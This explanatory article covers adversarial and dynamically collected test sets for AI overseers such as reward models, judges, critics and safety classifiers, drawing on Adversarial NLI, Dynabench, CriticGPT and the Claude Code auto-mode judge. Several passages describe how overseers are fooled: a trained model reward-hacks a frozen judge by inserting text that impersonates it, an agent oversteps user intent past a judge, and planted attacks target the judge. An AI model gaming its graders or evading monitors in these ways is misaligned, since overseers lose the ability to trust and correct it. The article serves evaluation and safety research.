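# Adversarially Mined and Dynamically Collected Test Sets for AI Overseers

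## What AI overseers are and why random test samples miss their worst errors

An AI overseer is a model, or a person helped by models, that judges whether another AI's output is acceptable. During training, developers use the overseer's verdict as the reward, the number the other model is trained to increase. After release, they use overseers to check what a model is about to do and block what looks harmful. In both roles, overseers check more than people could by hand, and people rarely review individual verdicts, so mistakes tend to go unnoticed.

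Researchers usually estimate an overseer's error rate by comparing its verdicts with the right answers on a random sample of cases. This works for common mistakes, but a sample of practical size will usually contain none of the rare ones, which can be the most harmful. Researchers therefore also have people, models and dishonest debaters search for cases that an overseer gets wrong, and keep those cases as a test set.

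### Kinds of overseer

A reward model reads a request and a response and returns a single number that estimates how much a human rater would like the response. Given a polite and a rude reply to the same complaint, it should score the polite one higher. Developers train such a model on many human ratings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of language models from China, describes this as the traditional approach to tasks with no easy automatic check. For these models, DeepSeek instead had the language model itself write an assessment against a rubric.

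Researchers call a language model that assesses outputs in this way a judge. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, now uses a second model as a judge. When the agent is about to run a risky command, such as deleting branches of a shared code repository, the judge reads the user's messages and the proposed command, then allows or blocks it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the judge is not shown the agent's own commentary because a persuasive justification might influence its decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August the judge's review would replace click-to-approve prompts in new sessions on most individual and team plans.

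A critic points out flaws and leaves the verdict to someone else. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had a Google model solve competition-style mathematics problems and then, in a second role, write a short attack on the solution: a skipped step, say, or an unjustified claim. A smaller model read both texts and decided whether the answer was right. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, that is, training on a judge's approval.)

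A verifier checks whether a solution is correct. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one that reads a mathematical proof, lists the problems it finds, and gives the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal gap. They used those scores as the reward for training a proof-writing model, which then scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human got 90.

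Finally, a person can judge a debate in which two debaters argue for different answers to a question, for example about a long story the judge has not read. The judge picks the more convincing side. Kenton and colleagues note that debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first trials with human debaters and judges, in 2022, but did help in a 2023 study with strong human debaters.

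The kinds overlap a good deal. DeepSeek's proof verifier is also a judge, and in training it does a reward model's job.

### False acceptance, false rejection and the two error rates

An overseer commits a false acceptance when it approves an output that is wrong or harmful, and a false rejection when it rejects an acceptable one. Papers on verifiers call a false acceptance a "false positive", but papers on systems that flag danger use that term for a false rejection, which makes their tables awkward to compare. Testers identify both kinds of error by comparing the overseer's verdict with a gold label, the answer they treat as correct.

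Testers take gold labels from whatever source is available. For a sum, a reference answer is enough. Shao and colleagues first had mathematicians score proofs by hand. In the last two rounds of training, they instead used an automated procedure that ran the verifier many times on each proof and used further runs to check whether the reported flaws were real.

Unreliable gold labels do the most harm where errors are rare. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial evaluation, gives a formula for the effect. If an event has true rate a, and the labeller catches a share t of the real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the measured rate averages t × a + f × (1 − a). If an overseer errs once in 10,000 verdicts, and the labeller catches every error but also wrongly flags one sound verdict in 100, the measured error rate is about 1%. That is about 100 times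 the true rate, because nearly all the flagged verdicts are sound.

Even with perfect labels, an overseer has two different error rates to measure. The average error rate covers everything it sees, while the tail error rate covers only the rare or deliberately chosen cases where errors do the most harm. Anthropic published both for the Claude Code judge. On 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, it let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For instance, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change but had never mentioned overwriting the project's history.

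If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a judge with those two rates errs on about 0.42% of all actions. If it approved every dangerous action, it would err on 0.50%. The overall error rate is therefore a poor measure to rely on, because it barely changes even when the judge misses every dangerous action.

Human overseers have the same problem. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and most of those approvals are right because most commands are harmless. To test how people handle the rare dangerous cases, Anthropic had a research vendor swap one prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share fell to about 5% among those who had already clicked through fifty or more prompts. The automated judge blocked 89% of the same commands, which is far better than the testers did but still a false acceptance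 rate of 11%.

### What a random sample can rule out

If an overseer's true error rate is p, the chance that a tester finds no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so the bound is about 3/n. With 300 error-free cases the bound is about 1%, and lowering it to one error in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free cases.

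Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight safety test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 items. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 trials has a 95% chance of completing a 520-prompt test without misbehaving, and an 81% chance of doing so on a 2,100-prompt test. The same calculation applies to an overseer's mistakes. Kaur partly defends such tests, since 299 clean cases are enough when the rate in question is 1%, but the tests are too small when the rate is 0.01%.

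The figure of 30,000 counts only cases where the error could have happened, so a random sample has to be larger. To show that an overseer approves fewer than one dangerous action in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 dangerous actions. If only one action in 1,000 is dangerous, that takes a random sample of 30 million. This is why Anthropic's set of real oversteps had only 52 items, which leaves the true miss rate anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

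Test cases are usually not independent either. Test writers tend to produce families of similar items from one template, and an overseer that gets one item right will often get the others in its family right. Kaur uses the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the family size and ρ the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 30,000 cases provide as much information as about 8,800 independent ones. A clean result on one distribution of cases also puts no limit on the error rate under another, unless the tester can say how the two are related.

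A random sample can also be used to forecast failures too rare to appear in it. Test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployments handle billions a day. To address this gap, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would draw out a bad response, instead of recording one pass or fail per query. They found that the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they could extrapolate by fitting a line through the ten highest scores. When they used only 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, they studied models that give out dangerous instructions, not overseers, and their method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test, which is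 no longer true once something is pushing towards the overseer's mistakes.

### When another AI is optimised for approval

An error rate of one in 1,000 may be tolerable if the overseer sees each output once and nobody selects among them. But many systems do select, for example through best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N candidates and the system keeps the one the overseer scores highest. If the overseer wrongly accepts one output in 1,000, the chance that 1,000 independent candidates include at least one false acceptance is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same overseer would have a 59% chance of making no recorded errors on a random test of 520 cases.

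When an overseer only answers yes or no and the system accepts any output that gets a yes, the share of accepted outputs that are correct depends on how common correct outputs are. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) shows that false rejections slow the search but can be offset by sampling more candidates, while false acceptances limit the share of approved outputs that are correct, however many candidates are sampled. That limit can be low on hard problems. If one candidate in 1,000 is correct and another one in 1,000 is a false acceptance, half of what the overseer approves is wrong.

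With graded scores, picking the top-scoring answer can become less reliable as the number of candidates, N, grows. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the top-scoring right answer with the top-scoring wrong one. If both groups' scores follow bell curves and right answers have the higher average, selection helps at first. With many candidates, the group with the larger standard deviation wins, whatever the averages. If that group is the wrong answers, they catch up at roughly exp(d²/2s²) candidates, where d is the gap between the averages and s is the difference between the standard deviations. With averages one unit apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, that is about 260 candidates. A system could therefore improve in tests at N = 10 or 50 but get worse in use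 at N = 1,000. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which studies models that control robots, tries picking candidates at random with odds that favour high scores, and reports only a modest improvement.

Human checks support the theory. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before a verifier passed one of its solutions, then had experts recheck a sample of the passed solutions. The experts found that 28% were wrong when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three to four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two language models that did the same rechecking put the error rate for five to eight attempts at 24% and 13%, so using either to supply gold labels would have underestimated that rate by at least half.

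Training applies the same pressure more thoroughly, because the model learns which of the judge's mistakes raise its reward. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on the approval of a frozen judge, one that stayed unchanged during training. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the accuracy of the answers fell. One trick was to insert text that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such text. A random sample of solutions from before training would have been a poor guide to how the judge performed by the end. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer.

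### Searching for errors

Testers want to find an overseer's rare errors before optimisation does. They can build test cases by rule. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) generates a grid of probe texts and measures, before any model trains against a verifier, how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. A verifier that checked only the final decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance. But cases built by rule reveal only the kinds of error their designer thought of, and a search can find others.

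In such a search, an attacker (a person or a model) looks for cases that the target (the model or overseer under attack) gets wrong. These cases make up a mined set. People can write cases against a live model, revising them after each verdict until the model errs. Models can generate many outputs and keep those that the overseer approves but a more reliable check rejects. A debater can also defend an answer that the organisers know to be false, and each debate that convinces the judge yields a case. Someone then has to check the gold labels, since an attacker who seems to have fooled the target may be the one who is wrong. The fooling rate is the share of attempts in which checkers confirm that the target erred.

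A frozen set is a mined set that doesn't change after release. Testers can use it to compare many overseers on identical cases, but it becomes less useful once developers tune on it. Dynamic collection happens in rounds. Developers update the target using what the attackers found, and the attackers then start again on the new version. The cases they mine against the current version are a fresh set. Shao and colleagues built a similar loop into training, in which the proof-writing model in effect served as the attacker. As it improved, it produced flawed proofs that the verifier could miss in a single pass, and these were used to train the next verifier.

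Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the Claude Code judge by planting synthetic attacks in records of real coding sessions, and gave Anthropic a set of those that succeeded. Anthropic hardened the judge against them, and Apollo retested it on other attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both groups, false acceptances fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the judge's weak points. Dynamic collection would add a new search for attacks that fool the hardened judge.

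## People writing examples against a live model: Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Language researchers developed much of the method for dynamic collection between about 2017 and 2021, working on text classifiers. They took the idea from computer security, where "build it, break it, fix it" contests had some teams write software and others attack it. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) applied it to a simple overseer, a classifier that decides whether a message in a conversation is offensive. Crowdworkers tried to write messages that the classifier would get wrong, and the researchers retrained it on the ones that succeeded. These messages contained less profanity than existing datasets and gave offence through figures of speech, negation or references that require outside knowledge. Classifiers trained on them were harder to fool.

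In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of loop on a much larger scale and recorded how hard each target model was to fool.

### From a writer's attempt to a test item

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a text entails a claim, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). An overseer does something similar when it checks a summary against its source.

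For older datasets such as SNLI and MNLI, researchers paid people to write claims with no model to fool, and the writers left clues to the correct labels. For example, words like "never" are common in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, trained a simple classifier that read only the claims, not the texts they were paired with. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI correctly, whereas guessing would get about a third. On Adversarial NLI, the same method got 42% to 43%.

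Nie and colleagues recruited writers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. In round 2, one writer received an encyclopedia passage about melee weapons, which people use in hand-to-hand combat, "by contrast with ranged weapons". The target label was contradiction, which the instructions phrased as "definitely incorrect". The writer had to produce a claim that contradicted the passage but that the model would label as something else. The writer wrote, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labeled this claim as entailed by the passage.

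After every attempt, writers saw the probability the model gave each label, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to fooling it. If the model was right, they tried again with the same passage and label, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds. If it was wrong, they explained why they thought it had made the mistake. Nie and colleagues raised the pay as the rounds got harder and added a bonus for each error that other people confirmed.

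Two checkers then judged the label. For the melee claim, one chose contradiction and the other neutral, so a third broke the tie by choosing contradiction, which confirmed the model's error. When the checkers agreed on a different label from the writer's, theirs replaced it, and when nobody agreed, Nie and colleagues discarded the example. At the end of the round, they trained a new model on the collected examples and older datasets, and writers began writing examples against that model.

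### Test items, test-only writers and ensembles

Only confirmed model errors could enter the test set. Attempts that the model got right went into the training data, mostly unchecked. The three rounds produced 162,865 training examples but only 3,200 test items and 3,200 development items. This restriction keeps the test set difficult and ensures that at least two people besides the writer agreed with each label.

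It also means that a score on the test set does not estimate accuracy on ordinary text. BERT, the language model targeted in round 1, scored about 87% on MNLI but 0% on the round 1 test set, because that set consists entirely of the model's mistakes.

Some writers' examples went only into the test set. A model trained on many examples by one person can learn that person's habits, such as a favourite way of phrasing contradictions, and would do well on that person's test items without understanding them. The final model scored 53.7% on the full test set and 49.7% on items by test-only writers. Nie and colleagues call such differences negligible, though the gap was between three and five points for the three models they compared.

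If there is only one target model, a writer who discovers one of its quirks can exploit it repeatedly. From round 2 onwards, Nie and colleagues therefore trained several copies of a stronger model, RoBERTa, each from a different random starting point, and picked one at random for each attempt. A trick that worked on only one copy would then usually fail. But the copies shared many weaknesses. The targets for rounds 2 and 3 scored only about 20% on the test sets that writers mined against them, below the 33% expected from guessing.

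### How hard the targets were to fool

What Nie and colleagues call the verified model error rate is the fooling rate. Their figures for each round, with the Wikipedia passages in round 3 also shown separately, were:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | BERT | RoBERTa ensemble | RoBERTa ensemble, retrained | same |
| Apparent errors | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% | 14.79% |
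| Confirmed errors (fooling rate) | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Mean seconds per confirmed example | 199 | 355 | 284 | 337 |

The fooling rate more than halved between rounds 1 and 2, but retraining on the first round's examples was only one of several changes. Nie and colleagues also switched to a stronger model, added another dataset to its training, had writers attack an ensemble instead of a single model, and allowed them twice as many tries. The table doesn't show how much each change contributed to the drop.

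Round 3 used the same model as round 2 with extra training data, but the texts also changed. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, while round 3 added news, fiction, how-to guides, and transcripts of court proceedings and presidential debates. On Wikipedia passages, the fooling rate fell from 8.07% in round 2 to 6.92% in round 3, so the model had become somewhat harder to fool on familiar material. The overall rate hid this improvement, rising slightly to 8.60% because the model was fooled more often on the new sources.

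The number of tries and the amount of time needed to find a failure both measure robustness. An attacker who can keep trying will eventually succeed against any target that makes errors, so a more robust target is one that takes longer to break. The mean number of tries is close to what the apparent error rate implies. If 29.68% of attempts appear to succeed, one success should take about 1/0.2968 attempts, or 3.4. Time also reflects the effort that goes into each attempt. Even in round 2, people with no special training needed less than six minutes on average per confirmed example.

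Both measures depend on the writers as well as the target model. Nie and colleagues point out that error rates are comparable between rounds only if the writers are equally good and the texts equally difficult. Time is especially sensitive to these differences. Writers took less time on average per confirmed example in round 3 than in round 2, although the mean number of tries was the same.

The kinds of mistake also changed between rounds. In a sample of 500 development items per round, reasoning about numbers and dates appeared in 38% of round 1 items and 32% of round 2 items, but in fewer than a fifth of round 3 items. The change of sources probably explains part of the drop, since Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) later coded all three development sets by hand in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* to find which types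 of inference the models still got wrong.

### Dynabench

Dynabench turned this procedure into a website. In its launch post, Meta AI proposed judging models by how hard they are to fool. Researchers chose one or more target models, and anyone from paid crowdworkers to linguists could try to fool them in a browser. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a few additions to the original procedure. Writers could see which words had most affected the model's answer, and they explained separately why their example was correct and why the model might have failed. A fourth round of NLI also used an ensemble of two different model designs, so that the examples would be less specific to one design.

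Dynabench opened with four tasks: NLI, answering questions about a passage, classifying sentiment, and detecting hate speech. For sentiment, Kiela and colleagues found that writers asked to edit a real review produced more varied language than those asked to start from scratch.

Dynabench's main metric was again the fooling rate. Kiela and colleagues report 33.24% for NLI, 33.74% for question answering, 35.00% for sentiment and 43.90% for hate speech, but warn against comparing tasks because the target models and interfaces differed. The NLI figure is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 9.52% that Nie and colleagues had reported for the first three rounds, which supplied more than 99% of the platform's NLI examples. The two papers must have counted differently, so a fooling rate is hard to interpret without its exact denominator.

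Kiela and colleagues also discuss several objections. Writers who concentrate on a model's current weakness may stop testing for old ones, so nobody notices if a retrained model forgets what it had learned. The researchers therefore recommend testing on every round so far and on good ordinary test sets. Examples mined against today's models may also not be the ones that future models get wrong, and the researchers concede that they can't guarantee otherwise. The method is also expensive. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, and the cost rises as targets improve and more attempts fail.

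At first, adding a task to Dynabench took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of that work with a short configuration file. By then, the platform had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of collection, and 5,595 crowdworkers had contributed to a total of 559,229 examples. One of the NLI projects studied what happens over many more rounds. The organisers of a machine translation competition used Dynabench to rank models, without collecting any examples.

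Meta's researchers later handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for benchmarks of computing hardware. The old code page, Facebook Research's *Dynabench*, now directs contributors to the consortium's version. MLCommons planned to use the platform for DataPerf, a competition on dataset quality. MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* names Dynabench as the platform for its data research group. That group still lists adversarial collection among its interests, but the platform now has a much broader purpose than fooling models.

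### Hate-speech classifiers

Hate-speech detection is the Dynabench task closest to an overseer's work, since the classifier decides whether a text is acceptable. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired and trained 20 annotators to attack a classifier over four rounds. The first classifier was trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets, yet it got 54.7% of the annotators' entries wrong. In the next three rounds the error rate was 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7%.

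The overall figures combine two kinds of error that changed differently. The classifier's false rejections, in which it labelled harmless text as hateful, fell from 64.6% of harmless entries in round 1 to 38.9% in round 2 and 23.7% in round 4. Its false acceptances fell from 49.2% of hateful entries in round 1 to 29.7% in round 2, then rose to 35.1% in round 3 and ended at 31.7% in round 4. All the improvement after round 2 came from fewer false rejections. This doesn't prove that the classifier had stopped getting better at catching hate, because the annotators were also improving, and from round 3 they based their entries on material from real hateful websites.

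The classifiers caught open hostility most easily. Across the rounds, they missed 18.2% of threats, compared with 46.4% of entries that expressed hostility indirectly and 55.4% of those that praised hateful people or movements. An average over all hateful entries would therefore depend heavily on how many of each type the annotators wrote.

From round 2 onwards, annotators created half the entries by changing an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its label, for instance by replacing "black people" with "the local council". They did this without seeing the model's response, so these entries were not attacks in the usual sense. Comparing a classifier's answers on the original and edited entries shows whether it responds to the meaning of a sentence or only to its offensive vocabulary.

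Some of Vidgen and colleagues' annotators wrote the same sentence many times, changing only the group named, partly because this reliably raised the error rate. The researchers banned such templates after round 2. They also found that the classifier performed substantially worse on entries by annotators whose work it had not been trained on, so they drew half of each test set from such annotators. Test-only annotators mattered more here than for Adversarial NLI because only 20 people wrote all the entries.

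As an outside check, Vidgen and colleagues ran the classifiers on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 cases that other researchers had built by rule. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first classifier to 95% for the last. The check was not fully independent, however, because the annotators in round 2 had worked from a list of known weaknesses, some of which HateCheck also tests.

### How current models score on Adversarial NLI

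Adversarial NLI has stayed difficult for longer than most benchmarks of its age. In 2020, GPT-3 scored barely above chance when given only a few examples. *Lost in Inference* (2024) found the test still challenging for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters.

In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight language models. Grok 4.7 had the highest average over the three rounds, 77.9%, but it was the only model that reasoned before answering, and they ran it on a subset of the items. Among the models that answered directly, Qwen3.8-27B scored 75.2%, GPT-4o 71.4%, Mistral Large 3 63.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 57.7%. The RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues released scored 56.1%, even though it had trained on more than 160,000 examples from the same collection, while the others were only given instructions. The tests did not include current flagship models from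 Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so 77.9% is probably not the best that AI can do.

The later rounds are still harder. OLMo 3 32B, an open model from 2025, scored 74.0% on round 1, 61.1% on round 2 and 56.8% on round 3, after a correction for its tendency to favour one answer. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six smaller models on round 3 alone, using macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to each of the three labels. Without examples in the prompt, the models scored between 45.5 and 61.5, and the best score with examples was 66.8. So the cases people mined against RoBERTa in 2019 are also hard for models that work quite differently, which partly answers the worry about future models.

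Some of the remaining errors may be disputes about the labels. *NOPE* (2021), which introduced another inference dataset, reports that individual annotators matched the majority label on 81.7% of Adversarial NLI examples, compared with about 89% on SNLI and MNLI. The Adversarial NLI figure isn't far above Grok's score, but the comparison is rough because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority.

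### Who can confirm the gold label

The method assumes that an example can fool the model without fooling another person. This was a reasonable assumption for NLI. Nie and colleagues had an expert review a sample of development items from each round, who flagged only 3% to 4% for ambiguity or a debatable label. Their checkers agreed with the writer's label about 85% of the time, similar to the rate for SNLI and MNLI.

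There was already reason to doubt this assumption. In rounds 2 and 3, checkers confirmed only about half of the cases in which a writer seemed to have fooled the model. *NOPE* reports that no label won a majority on 13.0% of items in Adversarial NLI, compared with about 2% in the two older datasets. Annotators can disagree without being careless, because there can be good reasons for choosing different labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, therefore had annotators explain their labels for 500 MNLI items and then judge whether each explanation was valid. The checker who called the melee claim neutral had a good reason, since the passage doesn't rule out a melee weapon that also works at a distance, but a majority vote counts such a case as a confirmed model error.

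Even carefully trained annotators disagreed about hate speech. Agreement among Vidgen and colleagues' annotators fell from 0.82 in round 2 to 0.55 in round 3 and 0.52 in round 4 as the entries became subtler, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Experts had to review nearly 1,000 entries in each of rounds 3 and 4.

Replacing the checkers with models brings a different limitation. In *VAULT* (2025), which automated the procedure, a language model wrote the claims and three others all had to agree on the label. This filter is sensible when the target is a small, older classifier, as it was there. If the target is as capable as the checkers, the filter will tend to discard the cases testers most need, those that are hard for both the target and the checkers.

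Overseers judge work that ordinary people often can't check, such as a long proof or a change to a large program. Wrong gold labels do the most harm where errors are rare, so even a vote among checkers may not be enough. Suppose an overseer errs on one attempt in 1,000, while writers are wrong about the correct answer in 50 attempts per 1,000, and the overseer rightly disagrees with them each time. If each checker independently sides with a mistaken writer 10% of the time, a vote with two checkers and a tie-breaker would wrongly confirm 2.8% of the writers' mistakes as overseer errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 attempts. More than half of the "confirmed" errors would then be the writers' own. In practice the share could be higher, because checkers do not err independently. Different readers often overlook the same flaw in a proof.

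## People paid to plant errors that an AI critic or classifier misses

When checkers can't reliably spot an error, their vote makes a poor gold label. Testers can instead pay someone to put an error into a piece of work. That person knows where the error is and why it is wrong, so the tester only has to check whether the overseer finds it.

### Summaries written to mislead

OpenAI tried a simple version of this in 2022. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries of stories and articles, then tested whether its criticisms helped people. They asked workers to write an honest summary of some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, then to write a misleading one with a flaw that would be hard to spot, and to describe that flaw.

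Other workers then listed every flaw they could find, and some of them were shown eight of the model's criticisms. Workers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the criticisms and 27% of the time without them, each with a standard error of about five percentage points. The texts were a few thousand words long and the workers were told to read only as much as they needed, so the 27% partly reflects skimming.

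Saunders and colleagues needed the planted flaws because a count of complaints was ambiguous. On summaries written by the model, workers found something to criticise in 54% of cases without a model's help and 78% with it. The extra complaints could have identified real flaws, or workers could have been accepting bad criticisms because a model had suggested them. A planted flaw is definitely there, so finding it more often is a real improvement. The writers of the misleading summaries also judged workers' other complaints about them, and considered 71% valid when workers had help and 73% when they did not.

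These writers were trying to mislead people and had no critic to test their planted flaws on. The resulting set contains flaws they expected to be hard to find, but a model may miss different ones.

### Planting bugs against CriticGPT

OpenAI added a live critic two years later. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model trained to review code. It reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, and comments on passages it quotes from the answer. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers, because they were missing errors and their ratings became training data.

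To collect cases, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code. In one example, a function that should return n separate empty lists instead returns the same list n times, so adding an item to one list adds it to all of them. The code still runs, and a test that only counts the lists would pass.

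Next, the contractor checked the bug against an AI critic, which reviewed the code three times. If it caught the bug all three times, the contractor was supposed to think of a trickier one. McAleese and colleagues did not strictly enforce this rule, but they report that working against a critic made the bugs noticeably harder for both the critics and the researchers to find.

The rule is lenient even when contractors follow it. If a critic catches a bug with probability q in each independent review, it misses the bug at least once in three reviews with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes about 88% of the time, and one that it catches 90% of the time passes about 27% of the time. The rule mostly removes bugs that the critic nearly always catches. In Adversarial NLI, by contrast, the target model had misclassified every test item.

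McAleese and colleagues updated the contractors' critic twice during several months of collection, which makes the study a case of dynamic collection. Contractors planted many of the training bugs against ChatGPT and many others against an early version of CriticGPT. The researchers held back some of the planted bugs as a test set but never released the data, so outsiders can't run newer critics on it.

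### Scoring a critique against a known bug

McAleese and colleagues call their main measure critique-bug inclusion. A contractor reads the description of the planted bug, then reads a critique and rates whether it pointed out that bug, from 1 ("definitely missed") to 7 ("definitely included"), with 4 for unsure.

It is much easier to judge whether a critique mentions a planted bug than whether the critique is good. Contractors agreed with one another more often on whether a critique mentioned the bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated code, but agreed significantly more when the code had a planted bug with a description.

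According to OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, the contractor who inserted a bug also compared the critiques of that code for training. One of the critiques was the contractor's own description of the bug, and contractors tended to rate their own descriptions more generously than independent raters did. In the final tests, nobody rated a critique they had written.

A planted bug is only a partial gold label, because ChatGPT's original answer may have contained other bugs. A critic that finds one of those but misses the planted bug gets no credit for bug inclusion.

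Contractors' edits can also leave traces that let a critic find planted bugs without understanding the program, much as simple classifiers could often label older inference datasets without reading the passages. To check, McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a contractor had tampered with a piece of code. Small classifiers did poorly and accuracy rose smoothly with model size, so there was probably no obvious giveaway. There could still be a subtle one, since a larger model may be better both at understanding bugs and at recognising a contractor's style. On the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time, so they can't have been relying only on what the classifier had learned.

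### Planted bugs and natural bugs

McAleese and colleagues also tested critics on bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, taken from answers that a rater had marked down while pointing out a clear problem. A person had therefore already caught every one of these natural errors, and they were easier for people to find and less severe on average than the planted bugs. Neither set contains natural errors that people overlook, which a tester would most like to have.

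Human contractors reviewed the same code for comparison. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each answer, and could run the code and look things up. ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker performance mainly to fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

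Contractors looked for bugs to plant that AI critics miss, which should have put the models at a disadvantage against people, but the models still did much better. The comparison between CriticGPT and ChatGPT is less fair, because many of the planted bugs were included because ChatGPT had missed them. The natural bugs weren't selected this way, and on those, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's 63% of the time.

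Training on planted bugs also changed which errors the critic reported. The basic version of CriticGPT had a larger advantage over ChatGPT on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. On natural bugs it could even be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, partly because ChatGPT had received more training. When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training, CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false claims. Critics trained without planted bugs did far worse on both kinds of bug in automated tests. So planting bugs was a good way to train a critic to find natural errors, but a score on planted bugs probably overstated how well it would find natural ones.

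### Bugs that the critics invented

A critic can raise its score for bug inclusion by flagging everything as a problem. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques were more likely to include the known bug, and that models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and nitpicks less often than ChatGPT, but both did so much more often than people. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments fell between the people and the AI critics, and they often deleted comments but seldom added any.

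McAleese and colleagues built a search procedure to control this trade-off. It generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus to each one's reward model score for every passage of code it quotes, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also make more false claims. The researchers don't know which setting would be best for the people rating ChatGPT's answers.

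Every program in both test sets has a bug, so neither can be used to measure how often a critic would object to correct code. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to measuring this. CriticGPT reviewed answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not code, and people then checked the answers it objected to. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second raters looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. CriticGPT was therefore finding real errors that people had missed, but about three quarters of its objections were wrong or too minor to matter much.

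OpenAI later chose fewer false alarms for the code reviewer it deployed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues argue that people stop using a noisy reviewer, so it should comment only when the chance that the comment is correct, multiplied by the loss it would prevent, outweighs the effort of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. For the automated checks used in training, where nobody has to read the complaints, they accept more false alarms to catch more errors. A test score for either kind of overseer is therefore hard to interpret without the overseer's false rejection rate.

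### How long it takes to find a failure

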